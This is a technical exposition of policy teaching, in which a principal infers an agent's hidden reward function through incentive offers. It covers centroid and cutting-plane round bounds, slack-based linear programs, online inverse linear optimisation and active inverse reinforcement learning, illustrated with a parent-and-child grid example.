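Each round makes progress in one of two ways. If the agent does not follow the predicted policy, its response rules out the guess, just as with a fixed target. If it does, the record rises by at least κ, which can happen only a limited number of times because the principal's value is bounded above. At the end, the principal has a policy worth at most κ less than the best one it could have induced with margin ε. A larger κ requires fewer rounds, but the principal may miss a small improvement.

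The algorithm as printed can record an offer that exceeds the budget. The principal checks the budget against the policy it expects but updates the record using the policy it observes, and the agent may collect more than expected. Suppose the parents spend their whole budget on a payment at home, expecting a detour that delays the child by two steps. If the child comes straight home, it collects the payment two steps earlier, which costs about twice the budget after discounting. The parents are also happier with this route, so the algorithm records the offer as the best so far. To fix this, the principal can compute the actual cost from the offer and the child's policy, and leave the record unchanged if the cost exceeds the budget. The search still ends, because the unexpected response removes the guess.

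### A binary search over values

Raising the required value by κ after each success can be slow. If the possible values span 3 units and κ is 0.01, the principal might make 300 improvements. In their general treatment of environment design, Zhang and colleagues (2009) use a binary search instead, testing a value halfway between what the principal already has and the highest value that might still be possible.

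The search also covers changes other than payments, such as a new page layout, and the loop stays almost the same. The principal knows the new environment after each change, so the agent's reward is still the only unknown in the constraint that follows from the agent's response. However, choosing the next change can be much harder, because a change in the transition probabilities multiplies the reward instead of adding to it as a payment does, so the program is no longer linear.

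The search starts with a lower and an upper limit on the value of the outcome to the principal, and proceeds as follows.

1. Set the goal halfway between the two limits.
2. Choose a guess that fits all past responses and a permitted change that would reach the goal if the guess were right. Make the change and observe the agent. Repeat until the agent's behaviour reaches the goal or no guess remains.
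3. If the agent reached the goal, record the change and raise the lower limit to the value observed plus κ. If no guess remains, reduce the upper limit to the goal.
4. Go back to step 1, unless the limits have met.

This example returns to the parents and assumes that the child only ever stays at the park or takes a shortest route home. The parents start with limits of −2 and 1, and the algorithm immediately adds κ to the lower one. Their first goal is about −0.5. If an offer brings the child home through the park, the value is −0.14 and the lower limit rises to −0.13. The next goal is about 0.44, which no policy can reach, so the parents reduce the upper limit without making an offer. The goal after that is about 0.15, which the child can reach only by avoiding the park. The parents now make offers until the child avoids the park or no guess remains.

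In the example with 300 possible small improvements, Zhang and colleagues would count at most nine changes to the limits. The saving applies only to the goals. An ambitious goal may take many refused offers before the principal can give it up, but these are not wasted, because the principal keeps every response when it moves to the next goal. (Taken literally, step 4 is also too strict. After a run of failures, halving the gap never quite closes it, so a working version should stop once the gap is negligible.)

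Ties need less care here than with a fixed target, because the principal plans for the worst case and requires only that the worst of the tied policies reach the goal. When there are finitely many guesses, no margin is necessary, because every failed offer removes at least one guess. When the guesses form a continuum, Zhang and colleagues also require the predicted behaviour to stay the same if the guess is slightly off, so that a failure removes a small region rather than a single point.

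One worked case is an agent that divides its effort among tasks to minimise its total cost. Part of the cost of each task is external, such as time or money, and the principal can change it within limits. The rest is the agent's private dislike of the task, which the principal has to infer. When the costs are known, there is a single target decision, and the measure of the principal's value is linear, finding the best change to the external costs is again a linear program.

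The fixed target is a special case of this search in which the target is worth 1 and everything else 0, so one goal is enough. If the value of the target instead falls as the payment rises, the principal keeps searching after the first success for a cheaper offer. In the two-state example, the child with x = 5 refused 4.65 and accepted 5.425. The parents could try a payment halfway between the two, about 5.04, and the child would still go home. They would save almost 0.4, but the child would prefer going home so slightly that a small change in what the child values could reverse that preference.

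## How many rounds are needed

The number of rounds depends on how the principal chooses its guesses. In the example with two places, parents who guess the midpoint bring home the child with x = 5 on the third offer, while parents who always guess the lowest remaining value may need 26 offers. Either rule is workable when only one number is unknown, but when the reward for every state is unknown, a poor rule could take too long to be practical.

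### A limit for any choice of guess

A refusal rules out the guess and everything close to it. To see how close, suppose that the offer gives the target policy a margin of ε in Q values under the guess R̂, and then change the guessed reward in every state by at most δ. The value of each state changes by at most δ/(1 − γ), because the discounted number of steps is 1/(1 − γ). The advantage of the target action is γ times the difference between two expected values, so it changes by at most 2γδ/(1 − γ). The target policy stays strictly optimal as long as this is less than ε, which means as long as no reward changes by as much as

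δ = ε(1 − γ)/(2γ)

An agent with any of these nearby reward functions would have accepted the offer. A refusal therefore removes a cube around the guess, extending δ in each direction. Zhang and Parkes use this cube to prove that their search ends. In the example with two places, δ is 0.05, so the formula guarantees that a refusal removes every x within 0.1 of the guess. The refusal actually removes every x up to 0.2 above the guess. The formula guarantees less because it allows for a worst case that cannot occur in this example.

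If we divide the space of reward functions into cells of side δ, two reward functions in the same cell differ by less than δ in every state, so a refusal that removes one also removes the other. The principal therefore never guesses twice in the same cell, and there are at most as many refusals as cells. This bound holds for any rule for choosing guesses.

In the workshop paper, Zhang and Parkes put the number of cells at (R_max/δ)^|S|. But rewards run from −R_max to R_max, so the region is 2R_max wide and the number should be (2R_max/δ)^|S|. (The printed figure would be right for cells of side 2δ, but those are too large for the argument, since two guesses can be little more than δ apart.)

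The experiments with the walking child provide realistic values for the formula. The grid has 16 squares, γ is 0.7, ε is 0.01, and R_max is 4, twice the largest reward in the problem, so δ is about 0.0021. The printed formula then gives about 10^52 rounds and the corrected one about 10^57, which proves only that the parents will finish eventually. Halving ε multiplies either figure by 2^16, or 65,536.

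The limit is much lower if the principal considers only a finite list of possible reward functions, because each failure rules out at least one of them. A company that sorts its customers into 50 types can fail at most 50 times with any one customer, if that customer belongs to one of the types.

### Guessing the centre

A refusal usually eliminates far more than the tiny cube around the guess. With a fixed target, the candidates form a convex set both before and after the offer, and the set after it no longer contains the guess. Some plane through the guess therefore has all the remaining candidates on one side, and the refusal has eliminated every candidate on the other side. (In more than three dimensions, the "plane" is a hyperplane, the set of points that satisfy one linear equation.)

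The share of the set that the plane cuts off depends on where the guess was. If the guess was near a corner, the plane may cut off almost nothing. If it was the centroid, the average of all points in the set, the plane cuts off at least 1/e of the volume, or about 37%. This follows from Branko Grünbaum's 1960 proof that any half-space containing the centroid of a convex set contains at least that share of its volume. In one dimension the centroid is the midpoint and the share is one half, which is ordinary bisection. The guaranteed share falls as the number of dimensions grows.

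Each refusal thus leaves at most 63% of the volume. Zhang and Parkes conclude that a principal that always guesses the centroid needs at most

|S| log_b(R_max/δ) rounds, where b = 1/(1 − 1/e) ≈ 1.58

The expression is the logarithm of the number of cells. Every refusal divides the volume by at least b, so after this many refusals, less than one cell's volume is left. The logarithm turns the number of states from an exponent in the earlier bound into a factor.

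For the walking child, this gives about 263 rounds, or about 287 with the full width of 2R_max. At one offer per school day, either number would take more than a school year. Simulated principals needed far fewer rounds, around ten on average in one set of problems with up to 100 states.

The bound is also much less sensitive to the margin. Halving ε adds about 24 rounds instead of multiplying the total by 65,536. A more patient agent takes longer to teach, because small changes in its rewards add up over more steps and δ shrinks. Raising the discount factor from 0.7 to 0.99 increases the number of rounds from 287 to 418.

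### Estimating the centroid

Computing the centroid exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a difficult puzzle, but the principal can estimate it. Dimitris Bertsimas and Santosh Vempala showed in 2004 that it is enough to average a set of random points whose number is proportional to the number of dimensions. With high probability, any plane through this average still cuts off a fixed share k of the volume, somewhat less than 1/e. If k were 30%, the 287 rounds would become 369.

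Drawing the points takes most of the computation. The method starts from a point in the set and takes small random steps, staying inside, until its position is close to uniformly random. Zhang and Parkes estimate that this takes on the order of |S|⁴ steps of |S|² operations each, or |S|⁶ operations in total. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 17 million operations per round for 16 states and a trillion for 100 states. Finding an incentive for the resulting guess then requires only a linear program. The method runs in polynomial time, but Zhang and Parkes doubted that it would scale well to large problems and proposed faster rules for choosing guesses.

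### When the remaining set is thin

A region with little volume can still require many guesses. For example, the indifferent child with x = 3.1 may reveal its exact x at the first offer. The reward functions that fit then form a line, which has no area, but the parents still have to make another offer. Several refusals could also leave an extremely thin sliver almost as long as the original region. Its volume may be less than one cell's even though it passes through hundreds of cells.

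The workshop paper derives the number of rounds directly from the shrinking volume and does not address slivers. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in their general treatment of environment design by changing the algorithm so that the principal deliberately learns less from each refusal.

After a refusal, the principal finds a plane that separates the remaining candidates from a small cube around the failed guess. It then slides the plane back until it almost touches the guess and keeps everything on the side away from the guess, including some reward functions that the response has ruled out. The plane still passes next to the centroid, so the cut is still large. Moving the plane back also leaves room around the true reward function, so a whole cube centred on it survives every cut. The remaining volume can therefore never fall below that of the cube. If the principal has made so many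 cuts that the volume would have to be smaller, it can stop and report FAILURE.

This argument requires three conditions:

- The true reward function must allow a solution with some room to spare. If the principal requires each offer to work throughout a cube of side w around its guess, then some offer must work throughout a cube of side 2w around the truth. Otherwise the points near the truth might not be candidates themselves, and the surviving cube could disappear.
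- The set of candidates must be convex in every round. Grünbaum's theorem does not apply to a set shaped like a horseshoe, whose centroid can lie outside it.
- The principal needs a "separation oracle", a routine that finds the separating plane. When all the constraints are linear, another linear program does this.

(The surviving cube must also fit within the assumed limits on the rewards.)

For the walking child with a fixed target, the theorem gives a limit of 288 rounds, one more than the corrected count. If some offer would teach the child with a margin of 0.01, the parents should demand a margin of only 0.005 under their guesses, which makes w equal to the δ used above. The theorem's limit uses the full width of the region, so it already includes the factor of two.

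Convexity is the condition most likely to fail. If the parents have no fixed target and will accept any result worth at least a certain amount, several policies would satisfy them. One reward function may allow them to bring the child home through the park and another to bring it straight home, while a mixture of the two reward functions allows neither within the budget. For this problem, Zhang and Parkes proved only that the search ends.

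If the target is fixed but the principal also searches for a cheaper offer, the limit applies to each goal in the binary search. Nine goals would take at most 9 × 288 = 2,592 rounds. This bound is pessimistic because the principal keeps what it has learned when it moves from one goal to the next.

### A refusal as a cut

In these proofs, convexity guarantees that a separating plane exists. The agent's behaviour also provides one directly. Let d_T(s) be the discounted number of visits to state s under the target policy, and d′(s) the number under the policy π′ that the agent chose instead. The value of a policy, written d·R, is the sum over all states of its discounted visits to each state times the reward there.

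The principal designed its offer so that, under the guess, the target policy beats π′ by at least some value margin m:

(d_T − d′)·(R̂ + Δ̂) ≥ m

The agent chose π′, so under the true reward function π′ is at least as good:

(d′ − d_T)·(R + Δ̂) ≥ 0

Adding the two inequalities cancels the incentive and leaves

(R − R̂)·(d′ − d_T) ≥ m

The principal knows everything here except R, so the refusal tells it that the true reward function must lie on one side of a known plane. The guess lies on the other side, at least m/‖d′ − d_T‖ from the plane, where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. With m = 0 the plane would pass through the guess, so a positive margin lets the refusal rule out more candidate reward functions.

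In the example with two places and γ = 0.5, a child who stays at the park makes two discounted visits to the park and none to home, while the target policy gives one to each. The difference d′ − d_T is therefore +1 for the park and −1 for home, and the left side of the inequality is x minus the guessed x. When the parents guess that x is 2.9 and offer 3.1, m is 0.2. The inequality then requires x to be at least 3.1, which is what the parents learned from the refusal.

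The margin m depends on where the principal starts counting visits. If the agent departs from the target only in a state it never reaches from the usual start, the two policies have the same visits and m is zero. The principal can avoid this by counting from a state where the agent departs from the target. The first departure then happens immediately, and every departure loses the agent at least ε under the guess, so m is at least ε.

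The proofs of the round limits use only one inequality from each response, although the agent reveals a whole policy. With 16 states and 5 actions, a response supplies up to 64 inequalities. If, for example, the child faces a separate temptation on each of five weekdays and the budget is ignored, the parents can guess the midpoint for every day at once. The response shows whether each day's payment was enough, which removes about half the range for each day and leaves about 1/32 of the volume. The centroid theorem guarantees only that no more than 63% is left. In this case the number of rounds hardly depends on the number of days, while the theoretical limit grows in proportion to it.

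### Learning from another party's choices

Researchers have made rapid progress since 2025 on a closely related problem, online inverse linear optimisation. In each round, a learner sees a set of actions, each described by d numbers, and recommends one. It then sees which action an expert chose from the same set. The expert maximises a fixed weighted sum of the d numbers, but the learner never sees the weights or how much worse its recommendation was. The learner aims to limit its regret, which here is the total shortfall of its recommendations as measured by the expert's weights.

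*Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical resident who watches an attending physician choose treatments for patients. The resident sees each choice, but not how the physician weighs effectiveness against side effects.

The problem reduces to a game in which the learner guesses a hidden point and an adversary, after seeing the guess, answers with a direction in which the hidden point lies. The learner's loss in each round is the distance from the guess to the hidden point, measured along that direction. If the learner recommends the best action under its guessed weights and the expert chooses another, adding the inequalities as in the last section shows that the difference between the two actions is such a direction. In policy teaching, the hidden point is R, the guess is R̂, and the direction is d′ − d_T, scaled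 to length 1.

The losses of most early methods kept growing with the number of rounds T, first in proportion to √T and later to d⁴ ln T and d ln T. The first method to achieve d ln T, in 2021, used centroids. Its work per round grew with T because it had to track every past constraint. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) achieved the same d ln T with a fixed amount of work per round.

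A limit that does not grow with T had been known since 2021, but it was exponential in d, and later limits needed extra assumptions about the available actions. In August 2026, *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) proved a limit proportional to d for any number of rounds, without those assumptions. Its method chooses which action to recommend by a vote among tests, whose number grows like T to a power proportional to d. In September, Cai and colleagues achieved a limit proportional to d with only about d² arithmetic operations per round, plus one search for the best available action. An AI system, Cogentic, found the main result and its proof using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no human involvement after the initial prompt. The human authors checked the proof and extended it.

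The algorithm keeps a single guess instead of a set of candidates, and moves it a short way in the direction of each answer. If the child spends more time at the park than the target policy would, the parents would raise their guess for the park and lower it for the places the child neglected. The algorithm uses a matrix to record which directions it has explored, and takes shorter steps in those directions. The choice of step length removes the ln T. In one dimension, the squared step in round t shrinks roughly like 1/t² instead of 1/t. The sum of 1/t² stays bounded however many rounds there are, while the sum of 1/t grows like ln T.

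Later that month, *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) reduced the limit to a multiple of √d on average, using a randomised method whose running time has no polynomial limit. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) then achieved a multiple of √d with a deterministic method that runs in polynomial time. This method starts from the algorithm of Cai and colleagues but erases a recorded direction once the guess has moved far enough from where that direction was recorded. In the guessing game, its total loss is less than 6.4ρ√d, where ρ is the greatest possible length of the hidden vector.

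No method can improve on √d by more than a constant factor. Suppose each weight is either +1/√d or −1/√d, with a random sign, and each of the first d rounds concerns a different weight. The learner must choose between +1 and −1 before it has any information about that weight's sign. It is wrong half the time and loses 2/√d for each mistake, so its expected loss over d rounds is √d. In policy teaching, R_max limits each weight separately instead of limiting the length of the whole vector. With that kind of limit, the same argument gives a minimum loss in the guessing game proportional to d.

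These results assume that the expert's choices are at least as good as the learner's recommendations by the expert's own standard. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026) allows worse choices. It bounds the total loss relative to the expert's actual choices by a fixed amount plus a term that grows with the square root of the expert's total shortfall.

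### From total loss to the number of refusals

A limit on total loss also limits the number of refused offers. The following argument is a short derivation from the results above, not a published theorem.

Suppose that the budget is large enough to give the target policy a margin of m under whatever guess the algorithm makes. Each refusal then costs at least m/‖d′ − d_T‖ in the guessing game. The visits under each policy are non-negative and add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the length of their difference is at most √2/(1 − γ), and a refusal costs at least m(1 − γ)/√2. The longest possible reward vector has length R_max√|S|. With the limit from Gupta and colleagues, the total loss is less than 6.4 R_max|S|, and therefore

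number of refusals < 9.1 R_max |S| / ((1 − γ)m)

For the walking child with m = 0.01, the total-loss limit allows about 193,000 refusals, compared with 288 rounds for the centroid method. Halving the margin doubles the total-loss limit, which grows with 1/m, but adds only about 24 rounds to the centroid limit, which grows with log(1/ε).

The recent progress matters for this comparison because a loss that grows like √T would have allowed a number of refusals proportional to 1/m², and one that grows like ln T would have added a factor of about log(1/m). But even the best possible limit on total loss is a poor way to count refusals when the margin is small, because it allows for every refusal adding the smallest possible loss.

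The two approaches differ in what they guarantee. Cai and colleagues note that cutting-plane methods, which include the centroid method, need very few queries to find one good point, but many of the other points they try may be bad. In ordinary optimisation it can also be hard to tell which point was the good one, but a principal can see when the agent follows the target policy. Because the principal needs only one good offer, the centroid method's guarantee is more useful unless failed offers are expensive.

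The assumption about the budget is also a strong one. The centroid method guesses only reward functions for which the principal has an admissible offer, whereas the newer algorithms may guess one that is outside the consistent set or for which the principal cannot afford the necessary incentive. The principal can satisfy the ban on punishments by adding the same payment in every state until none is negative. This does not change the agent's behaviour, but it costs money.

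With unlimited money, the principal could cover the largest possible shortfall. For any guess within the limits on rewards, the left side of the inequality for a refusal is at most 4R_max/(1 − γ), or about 53 for the walking child, so an offer with a larger margin cannot fail. Below that bound, a larger margin means fewer refusals but more expensive offers.

The methods that recommend actions by voting or by drawing at random are harder to use here, because the principal needs a guess R̂ to compute its payments and neither Dewasurendra's method nor Sakaue's produces one. But Dewasurendra proves that the number of rounds with a shortfall above a given threshold grows only with the logarithm of one over the threshold, so methods that don't use centroids can also achieve logarithmic counts. The theorem does not directly limit the number of refusals, because the agent's shortfall from a refusal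 may be almost zero. For example, a child with x = 5 who turns down a payment of 4.99 would have lost very little by accepting it.

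## Choosing the next offer

Finding the centroid of a large problem takes a lot of computation, so Zhang and Parkes also proposed a way to choose guesses and offers that takes less. It uses slack, which measures how far a reward function is from violating an inequality, and so how much the reward function can change before the agent's policy changes.

In the inequality for the child at the park, the left side is 2.43 if the park is worth 1 a step and 0.77 if it is worth 0.5. The absolute values of the coefficients add up to 6.67, so changing each reward by at most δ changes the left side by at most 6.67δ. A child who values the park at 1 would therefore stay there even if every reward shifted by 0.36. For a child who values it at 0.5, a shift of 0.12 could change the decision.

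### What makes a refusal informative

The principal wants each refusal to rule out as many reward functions as possible. How many it rules out depends partly on the incentive. If the incentive gives the target policy more slack under the guess, a refusal rules out a larger region around the guess. Doubling the slack doubles the region's guaranteed width in every dimension.

The guess should also lie deep inside the consistent set, with plenty of slack in the inequalities that come from the agent's past behaviour. If it lies near the edge, much of the region around it is already outside the set, and the principal learns nothing from ruling that part out again. Zhang and Parkes call this slack "agent-side slack", and they use "target-side slack" for the slack in the inequalities for the target policy.

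With a limited budget, the principal has to trade agent-side slack against the strength of the agent's preference for the desired policy. The parents can increase the agent-side slack by guessing that the child likes the park more, but the same money then gives the child a weaker preference for going home.

### The slack program

The heuristic in the workshop paper balances the two by maximising a single number β, the smallest slack in any of the inequalities. It finds the guess R and the incentive Δ together:

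maximise β − λ Σ α(s), subject to

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(-1) R ≥ β

(P_π′ − P_a)(I − γP_π′)^(-1) (R + Δ′) ≥ β for every past offer Δ′ and the response π′

(P_T − P_a)(I − γP_T)^(-1) (R + Δ) ≥ β

α(s) ≥ R(s) and α(s) ≥ −R(s) in every state, and β ≥ 0

The first line of constraints covers the policy π that the agent followed before any offer, and the second line covers its responses to the offers so far. Together they push the guess away from the boundaries of the consistent set. The third line makes the agent prefer the target policy by at least β if the guess is right. The earlier conditions still apply, so the incentive must be admissible, no reward may exceed R_max, and the target policy must meet the strictness margin ε.

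The variables α(s) measure the size of the guessed rewards. Each must be at least R(s) and at least −R(s), and the program penalizes larger values, so each ends up equal to the absolute value of R(s). The constant λ sets the strength of this penalty. Without it, the program could gain slack just by inflating rewards, at least where this doesn't make the target policy more expensive.

(As printed, the constraints cover every action, including the one that each policy already prescribes. The row for that action is all zeros, which would force β to be zero, so the program has to leave these rows out. For the same reason, it has to treat two actions with identical effects as one.)

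In the example with two places, the child's original behaviour has a slack of x, and a payment p at home gives the target policy a slack of p − x. If λ is less than 1, the program's guess is x = 3 and its offer is the whole budget of 6, so both slacks are 3. This shortcut ends the search in one round but overpays a child who would have accepted less. If λ is greater than 1, the penalty outweighs the gain in slack and the guess drops to zero.

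When the parents have to divide the money, the program also chooses the split. For example, a child might face a temptation of size x₁ on Monday and one of size x₂ on Tuesday, and the two payments can total at most 6. We ignore discounting and assume λ is small. The program's first guess is 1.5 for each temptation, and it offers 3 for each day. A child with x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 1 goes to the park on Monday and comes home on Tuesday, so the parents learn that x₁ is at least 3 and x₂ is at most 3. The program's next guesses are 3.75 and 0.75. It offers 4.5 for Monday and 1.5 for Tuesday, and the child comes home on both days.

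### Its cost and its missing guarantee

In round t, the linear program has about 2t|S||A| constraints. With 20 states and 5 actions, it has about 2,000 constraints on 61 unknowns in the tenth round. About half are redundant, since an inequality with β on the right implies the same inequality with zero. With 100 states, it has about 10,000 constraints in the tenth round, while estimating the centroid takes roughly a trillion operations. Solving a linear program takes many more operations than it has constraints, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the gap widens quickly as the problem grows.

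The principal gives up the logarithmic bound on the number of rounds in return for this speed, because that bound applies only to the centroid and its sampled approximation. A cut through the deepest point of a set can remove very little of it. In a triangle with a base 1 unit wide and a height of 100 units, the point farthest from all three sides lies about half a unit from the base, and a cut through it parallel to the base may remove only about 1% of the area. Any cut through the centroid removes at least 44%.

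The heuristic may still be fast in practice. In their general treatment of environment design, Zhang and colleagues write that some heuristics converge quickly without any useful provable bound, and cite the 2008 simulations as an example.

A principal that wants the logarithmic guarantee can still use target-side slack to choose an incentive. The bound holds for any admissible incentive that would induce the target policy if the guessed reward function were correct. The principal can therefore guess the centroid and offer the incentive that gives the target policy the widest margin, which requires solving one more linear program.

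### Simulated walks home

To see how the choice of offer affects the number of rounds, Zhang and Parkes simulated the parents and the child on small grids. In these experiments the parents had no fixed target, so the slack heuristic requires mixed integer programs and works in stages:

1. Choose the guess with the most agent-side slack, less a penalty on reward size, among the rewards for which some affordable incentive would beat the best result so far.
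2. Compute the highest value the parents could reach if this guess were right.
3. Among the incentives that reach this value, offer the one with the most target-side slack.

Zhang and Parkes compared this two-sided heuristic with three others. One used the agent-side slack to choose the guess but skipped the last stage. The other two chose the most optimistic guess, the reward function under which the parents could achieve the most, one with the last stage and one without it.

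They generated the children's rewards in three ways. In "smooth" instances every road square had the same reward, in "bumpy" ones the road squares' rewards varied at random, and in completely random ones the reward of every square came from a uniform distribution. In the first two types, the child valued the park at 0.5 to 1.5 and home at 1 to 2, while the parents valued the park at −1.5 to −0.5 and home at 2 to 4. The smallest improvement κ was 0.01, the same as the strictness margin. The budget was usually large enough for the parents to bring the child home by way of the park, but rarely large enough to keep the child out of the park.

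Each result was an average over 10 instances. A run ended when the parents had found the best policy they could induce and proved it was the best, or after 50 rounds. The two-sided heuristic did best, averaging fewer than 7 rounds at every size from 6 to 16 states. On the larger grids, all four heuristics averaged fewer than 15 rounds.

The optimistic guess did poorly on the smaller grids when the parents skipped the last stage. Zhang and Parkes explain that it failed to induce a good policy early and that each refusal ruled out little of the reward space. This makes sense because an optimistic guess tends to assume that the child cares little about the park, and an offer barely sufficient for such a child will often fail. Choosing the incentive with the widest margin made the optimistic heuristic effective. The heuristic also has its own advantage, because the parents can stop searching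 as soon as they find the best policy if they have already ruled out anything better.

The averages include the rounds spent proving that no better policy was possible, so the parents may have found their best offer earlier. But any run that stopped at the limit of 50 rounds would have needed more than it contributed to the average. The sample is also small, with only ten instances per size.

Computing time limited these experiments more than the number of rounds did. Even with known rewards, a single mixed integer program took minutes to solve at 20 states, and the time appeared to grow exponentially with the number of states. The two-sided heuristic solves up to three of these programs in each round. Tighter limits on the possible rewards would probably reduce the solving time, because the large constants in the program depend on those limits.

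### The advertising network

With a fixed target, the principal needs only linear programs and can handle larger problems. In the workshop paper's simulation, an advertiser uses the slack heuristic to choose payments that will get a publisher to arrange its website's hyperlinks in a particular way. This took about ten rounds on average for problems with up to 100 states. Zhang and colleagues tested linear-programming heuristics in a simulated advertising network again in 2009 and also found them effective.

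For comparison, the centroid bound would be about 1,800 rounds for 100 states, using the discount factor, margin and reward limits from the walking child example. This bound counts only one cut per response.

These simulations show only that the search can be short for simulated agents that satisfy all the method's assumptions, including perfect planning. A real child who tries a new route out of curiosity would violate those assumptions, and the simulations did not test how many rounds the parents would need in that case. Zhang later applied the same general approach to crowdsourcing, where a system observes how participants work and uses what it learns to design their tasks.

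### Choosing an environment instead of a payment

Researchers who want to learn an agent's reward must also choose what to try next. They can change the environment and watch how the agent adapts, as Amin and Singh's observer does by moving walls in a grid. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) introduces a rule for choosing the changes.

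Their learner has a set of possible environments, which share the same states and rewards but differ in their transition probabilities. In each round it picks one, watches an expert perform the task there, and updates its beliefs about the expert's reward function. Demonstrations take the expert's time, so the learner can request only a few. It aims to learn a reward function that leads to good behaviour in all the environments, including those without demonstrations.

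The rule looks for the environment where the learner's present beliefs would serve it worst. For each environment T, the learner computes the expected loss of its best single policy, compared with knowing the reward function and acting on it:

loss(T) = min over π of the average of V\*(R, T) − V^π(R, T)

where V\*(R, T) is the highest value any policy can achieve in T with reward R, and the average is over the reward functions the learner considers possible, weighted by probability. The learner then asks for a demonstration in the environment with the largest loss. Since the value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards, the best single policy is the one that is optimal for the average reward function. If the loss is zero in every environment, the average reward function leads to optimal behaviour in all of them, and the learner has nothing more to gain.

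Suppose the parents think the park is equally likely to be worth 0.5 or 1 a step to the child, while home is worth 2 and the discount factor is 0.7. On the original route, the child stays at the park in either case, so the parents' uncertainty causes no loss. If the parents open a gate that leads from the park straight home, a child who values the park at 0.5 gets 1.9 from leaving and 1.67 from staying. A child who values it at 1 still prefers to stay, by 3.33 to 2.4. The best single policy is to stay, and its expected loss is half of 0.23, or about 0.12. The rule therefore selects the route with the gate, where the child's choice depends on how much the park is worth.

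Kleine Buening and colleagues give two reasons for measuring uncertainty by the loss it causes. First, the learner doesn't use demonstrations on states that no sensible policy would visit in any of the environments. Second, it avoids impossible environments, such as a maze with no way out, because all policies do equally badly there and so the loss is almost zero.

### Experiments with mazes and simulated robots

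The first experiment used a maze with three goal squares, each worth 1, and strips of lava worth −1. The learner could add, remove or move obstacles, and saw two demonstrations in each of three mazes. With the adaptive rule, it found all three goals and nearly all the lava. In a single fixed maze, it could find only the nearest goal, because the expert never had a reason to go to the others. Random obstacles also worked poorly, and sometimes blocked the expert completely.

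For larger problems, the learner cannot compute exact probabilities for every possible reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues combined their rule with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward model to distinguish the expert's behaviour from an imitator's. The learner estimates one reward function from each environment separately and another from all of them together. It then selects the environment where the joint estimate does worst, judged by the separate estimates.

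They tested this method on a continuous maze and three simulated robots, giving each method 50 demonstrations. For the adaptive learner and one that picked environments at random, these were spread over 5 environments (10 for the maze), while the other methods received all 50 in the same environment. The table shows the results in 10 new environments for each task, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100. Behavioural cloning copies the expert's actions without estimating a reward.

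| Task | Adaptive choice | Random choice | One environment | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

In all four tasks, learning from several adaptively chosen environments gave better results than learning from one. In the maze, more data from the single environment did not make up the difference. The evidence that the environments need careful selection is weaker. Adaptive choice did better than random choice in two tasks and slightly worse in the other two, and all four differences were less than twice their standard error. In Swimmer, where changes to gravity and the robot's body hardly mattered, simple copying beat every method that estimated a reward.

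The method also requires a lot of computation, because the number of policies the learner must optimise grows with the square of the number of rounds.

### A rule with a guarantee

Kleine Buening and colleagues did not prove how many demonstrations their rule needs. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method with such a proof. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the expert sometimes chooses worse actions, but less often the worse they are. The learner can therefore use how often the expert picks each action to estimate how strongly the expert prefers one action to another, as well as which one it prefers.

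For each environment P, the learner computes a matrix H_P that measures how strongly the expert's behaviour there would respond to small changes in the feature weights. Adding up these matrices over past demonstrations gives H, the information collected so far. The information gain from another visit to P is

g(P) = ‖H^(-1/2) H_P H^(-1/2)‖

where ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. With only one unknown weight, this is just the information available in P divided by the information already collected. The gain is large when P would reveal something about a combination of weights that earlier demonstrations left uncertain.

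Villin and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the learned reward's loss in P is at most the gain g(P) times a factor that is the same for every environment. The guarantee is therefore weakest in the environment with the largest gain, which is also where another demonstration adds the most information. Computing the gain requires a decent estimate of the reward, so the learner visits all the environments in turn before it starts to choose. After n rounds, the largest loss in any available environment shrinks roughly like 1/n, however many environments there are.

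The proof requires a long first phase, and the required length grows with the number of environments. In the experiments, a much shorter first phase was enough, and the method needed as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that competing methods needed to learn an equally useful reward.

### Learning the reward or reaching the target

An observer who can't change the environment may still be able to choose where in it the expert starts. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) studied this choice for learners that request whole demonstrations instead of single actions. Later that year, *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) separated two goals that such a learner might have. The first is to learn the reward function itself, for example to understand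 what motivates a mouse in a maze, and the second is only to find a policy of its own that performs well. A learner with only the second goal doesn't need to find out how much worse one action is than another once it knows which is worse.

A learner can also waste its questions by pursuing the wrong kind of uncertainty. An earlier method asks for demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. Bajgar and colleagues show that this method can keep asking for demonstrations in a "jail" that the expert cannot leave. All actions there are equally useless, so the expert picks at random and the learner learns nothing from the demonstrations.

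Their own rule for the second goal classifies each alternative action as no better, slightly better or much better than the learner's current choice. The learner starts the next demonstration where it expects to learn the most about these classifications. "Much better" means a gain of at least ε(1 − γ), where ε here is the total loss the learner will accept. If it loses less than this at every step, the discounted losses add up to less than ε. This was the first active method for learning from experts who sometimes make mistakes that came with a proof that the resulting policy is probably close to optimal.

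Policy teaching has a narrower aim than either of these. The principal needs only one offer that works for one target, and this affects which offer it should make. In the example with two places, suppose the parents consider every x from 0 to 8 equally likely. If they wanted to learn x, they would offer 4, because either answer eliminates half the range. Since they want the child to come home, they would do better to offer the full 6, which the child has a three-quarters chance of accepting. If the child accepts, they learn only that x is at most 6, but they don't need to make another offer.

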